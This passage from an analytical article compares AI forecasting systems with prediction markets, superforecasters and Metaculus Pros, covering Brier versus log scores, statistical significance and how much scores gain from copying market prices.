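A different forecaster ranks first in each column. Across all 24 entries, including the market price, the Brier score has a rank correlation of 0.77 with ECE but only 0.17 with the payout. Sixteen of the 23 models have Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.201, with 95% intervals of mostly ±0.005 to ±0.008, so much of the order among them could be due to chance. The payouts are even noisier.

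Some of the disagreement between Brier scores and payouts would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the market prices it at 50%. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, while one who says 90% has a worse score of 0.33. But the first bets on no and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second bets on yes and gains 10 cents, because the direction of the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, adds that a model can have a better Brier score because it is strong on sports, where the market is already accurate, and still earn less than a model that is strong on finance, where the market is less accurate.

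The team's checks also show how much a Brier score depends on the choice of questions. About three-quarters of the events were sports. On a subset of 152 events split equally among sports, politics, entertainment and everything else, GPT-5 scored 0.128, compared with 0.179 on the larger set the subset came from. The ranking of the five models the team checked didn't change.

Several models beat the market price when they forecast far ahead, but the market reacted faster to news and overtook them as the event approached. The benchmark therefore leaves out forecasts from the last three hours.

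Rewording the prompt changed the Brier score by at most 0.01 for five models on 100 events. Asking for a yes or no ten times and using the share of yeses as the probability was much worse than asking for a probability directly (0.239 versus 0.165 for GPT-5). Larger models asked about events seem to give steadier numbers than the small models in the earlier study of question formats.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

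Prophet Arena compares AI forecasts with the market's. ForecastBench also compares them with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning.

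The tests did not find a statistically significant difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one would be 0.41. For two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind, the probabilities were 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14. These results are compatible with equal accuracy or modest differences in either direction, and the institute says they fit parity better than AI superiority.

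ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which programs generate from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. These questions involve looking up long series and working out base rates, which suits language models. The institute therefore gave more weight to the market questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system had just become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

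Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. The AI systems have improved since then and answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute had listed this weakness among its caveats. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams, and earlier research found teams more accurate than individuals.

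It also expresses doubt that market questions test judgment about novel events. One of its examples is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which looks much like a dataset question. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This would remove the two-year gap, but not the objection that the superforecasters work alone.

### What copying the market price earns

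Good Judgment's other objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. In August 2026, Dominus calculated how a forecaster would score by only copying the price. These are the scores for market questions as of 11 August, on the Brier Index, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

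| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |

The institute's own test models scored about 16 points better when they were shown the price. Without it, they scored barely better than a constant 50% forecast, and even with it, they did worse than if they had copied it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below the score for copying the price.

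Dominus then tested each of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it reliably, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 below the market's. Taken alone, both results would be statistically significant (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to take them alone because other people had singled out those two before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention by leading the same leaderboard.

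This test is somewhat harder than Dominus describes. Dominus calls it a test against the price that forecasters were shown, but ForecastBench subtracts the error of the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Where both prices were known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a forecaster could beat the price in the prompt by 0.007 and still only tie in this test. The safest statement is that no system has reliably beaten the market's up-to-date price, and that most haven't beaten the old one either.

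A high score from copying the market price isn't a sign of cheating. A forecaster who sees a price of 36% and knows nothing more should believe 36%, and under a proper rule that is also the best report. Superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that it seemed about right. Dominus points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a system could have reached it independently. But the score alone doesn't separate the forecaster's contribution from the market's, so Dominus recommends that leaderboards also show the score from simply copying the price.

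*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's still gave better forecasts than the market alone.

A system can score worse than the market and still improve on it when the two forecasts are averaged. The Brier score of an even mix of two forecasters is the average of their scores minus a quarter of their average squared disagreement. If a system differs from the market price by ten percentage points on every question, the subtracted term is 0.0025, so the mix beats the market as long as the system's own score is less than 0.005 worse. A leaderboard that ranks systems by their individual scores doesn't show this benefit.

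### Metaculus and the log score

To compare AI bots with humans, Metaculus has professional forecasters, its "Pros", answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. In the newest result, published on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

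These points are Metaculus Peer scores, which are based on the log score, not the Brier score. Between two teams, the Peer score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. The last column converts the bots' scores into the probability they would have given the right outcome if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
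|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant | 59.8% |

Metaculus describes the change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 as a notable improvement by the bots, and the intervals for those two seasons don't overlap. The further gain in the summer could easily be due to chance. Each season has new questions, new bots and newer models, so the table doesn't show which of these closed the gap. The results do make Good Judgment's July 2026 remark that the Pros had led every quarterly competition by a large margin out of date.

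The result concerns the best bots as a group. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, and four of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot. Pros held nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer.

Bots do better against individuals elsewhere on Metaculus. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. He works with a company that enters an AI agent in the cup. The cup ranks forecasters by total points, which may favour bots because they can easily forecast on every question and keep updating their forecasts.

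Metaculus uses the log score, so its results can't be put on the same scale as ForecastBench's, and the two benchmarks could rank the same forecasters differently. If the Pros give 5% to something that then happens and the bots give it 1%, the bots lose 161 points, enough to cancel a one-point lead on 161 other questions. Under the Brier score, the bots would do only 0.078 worse than the Pros on the same question.
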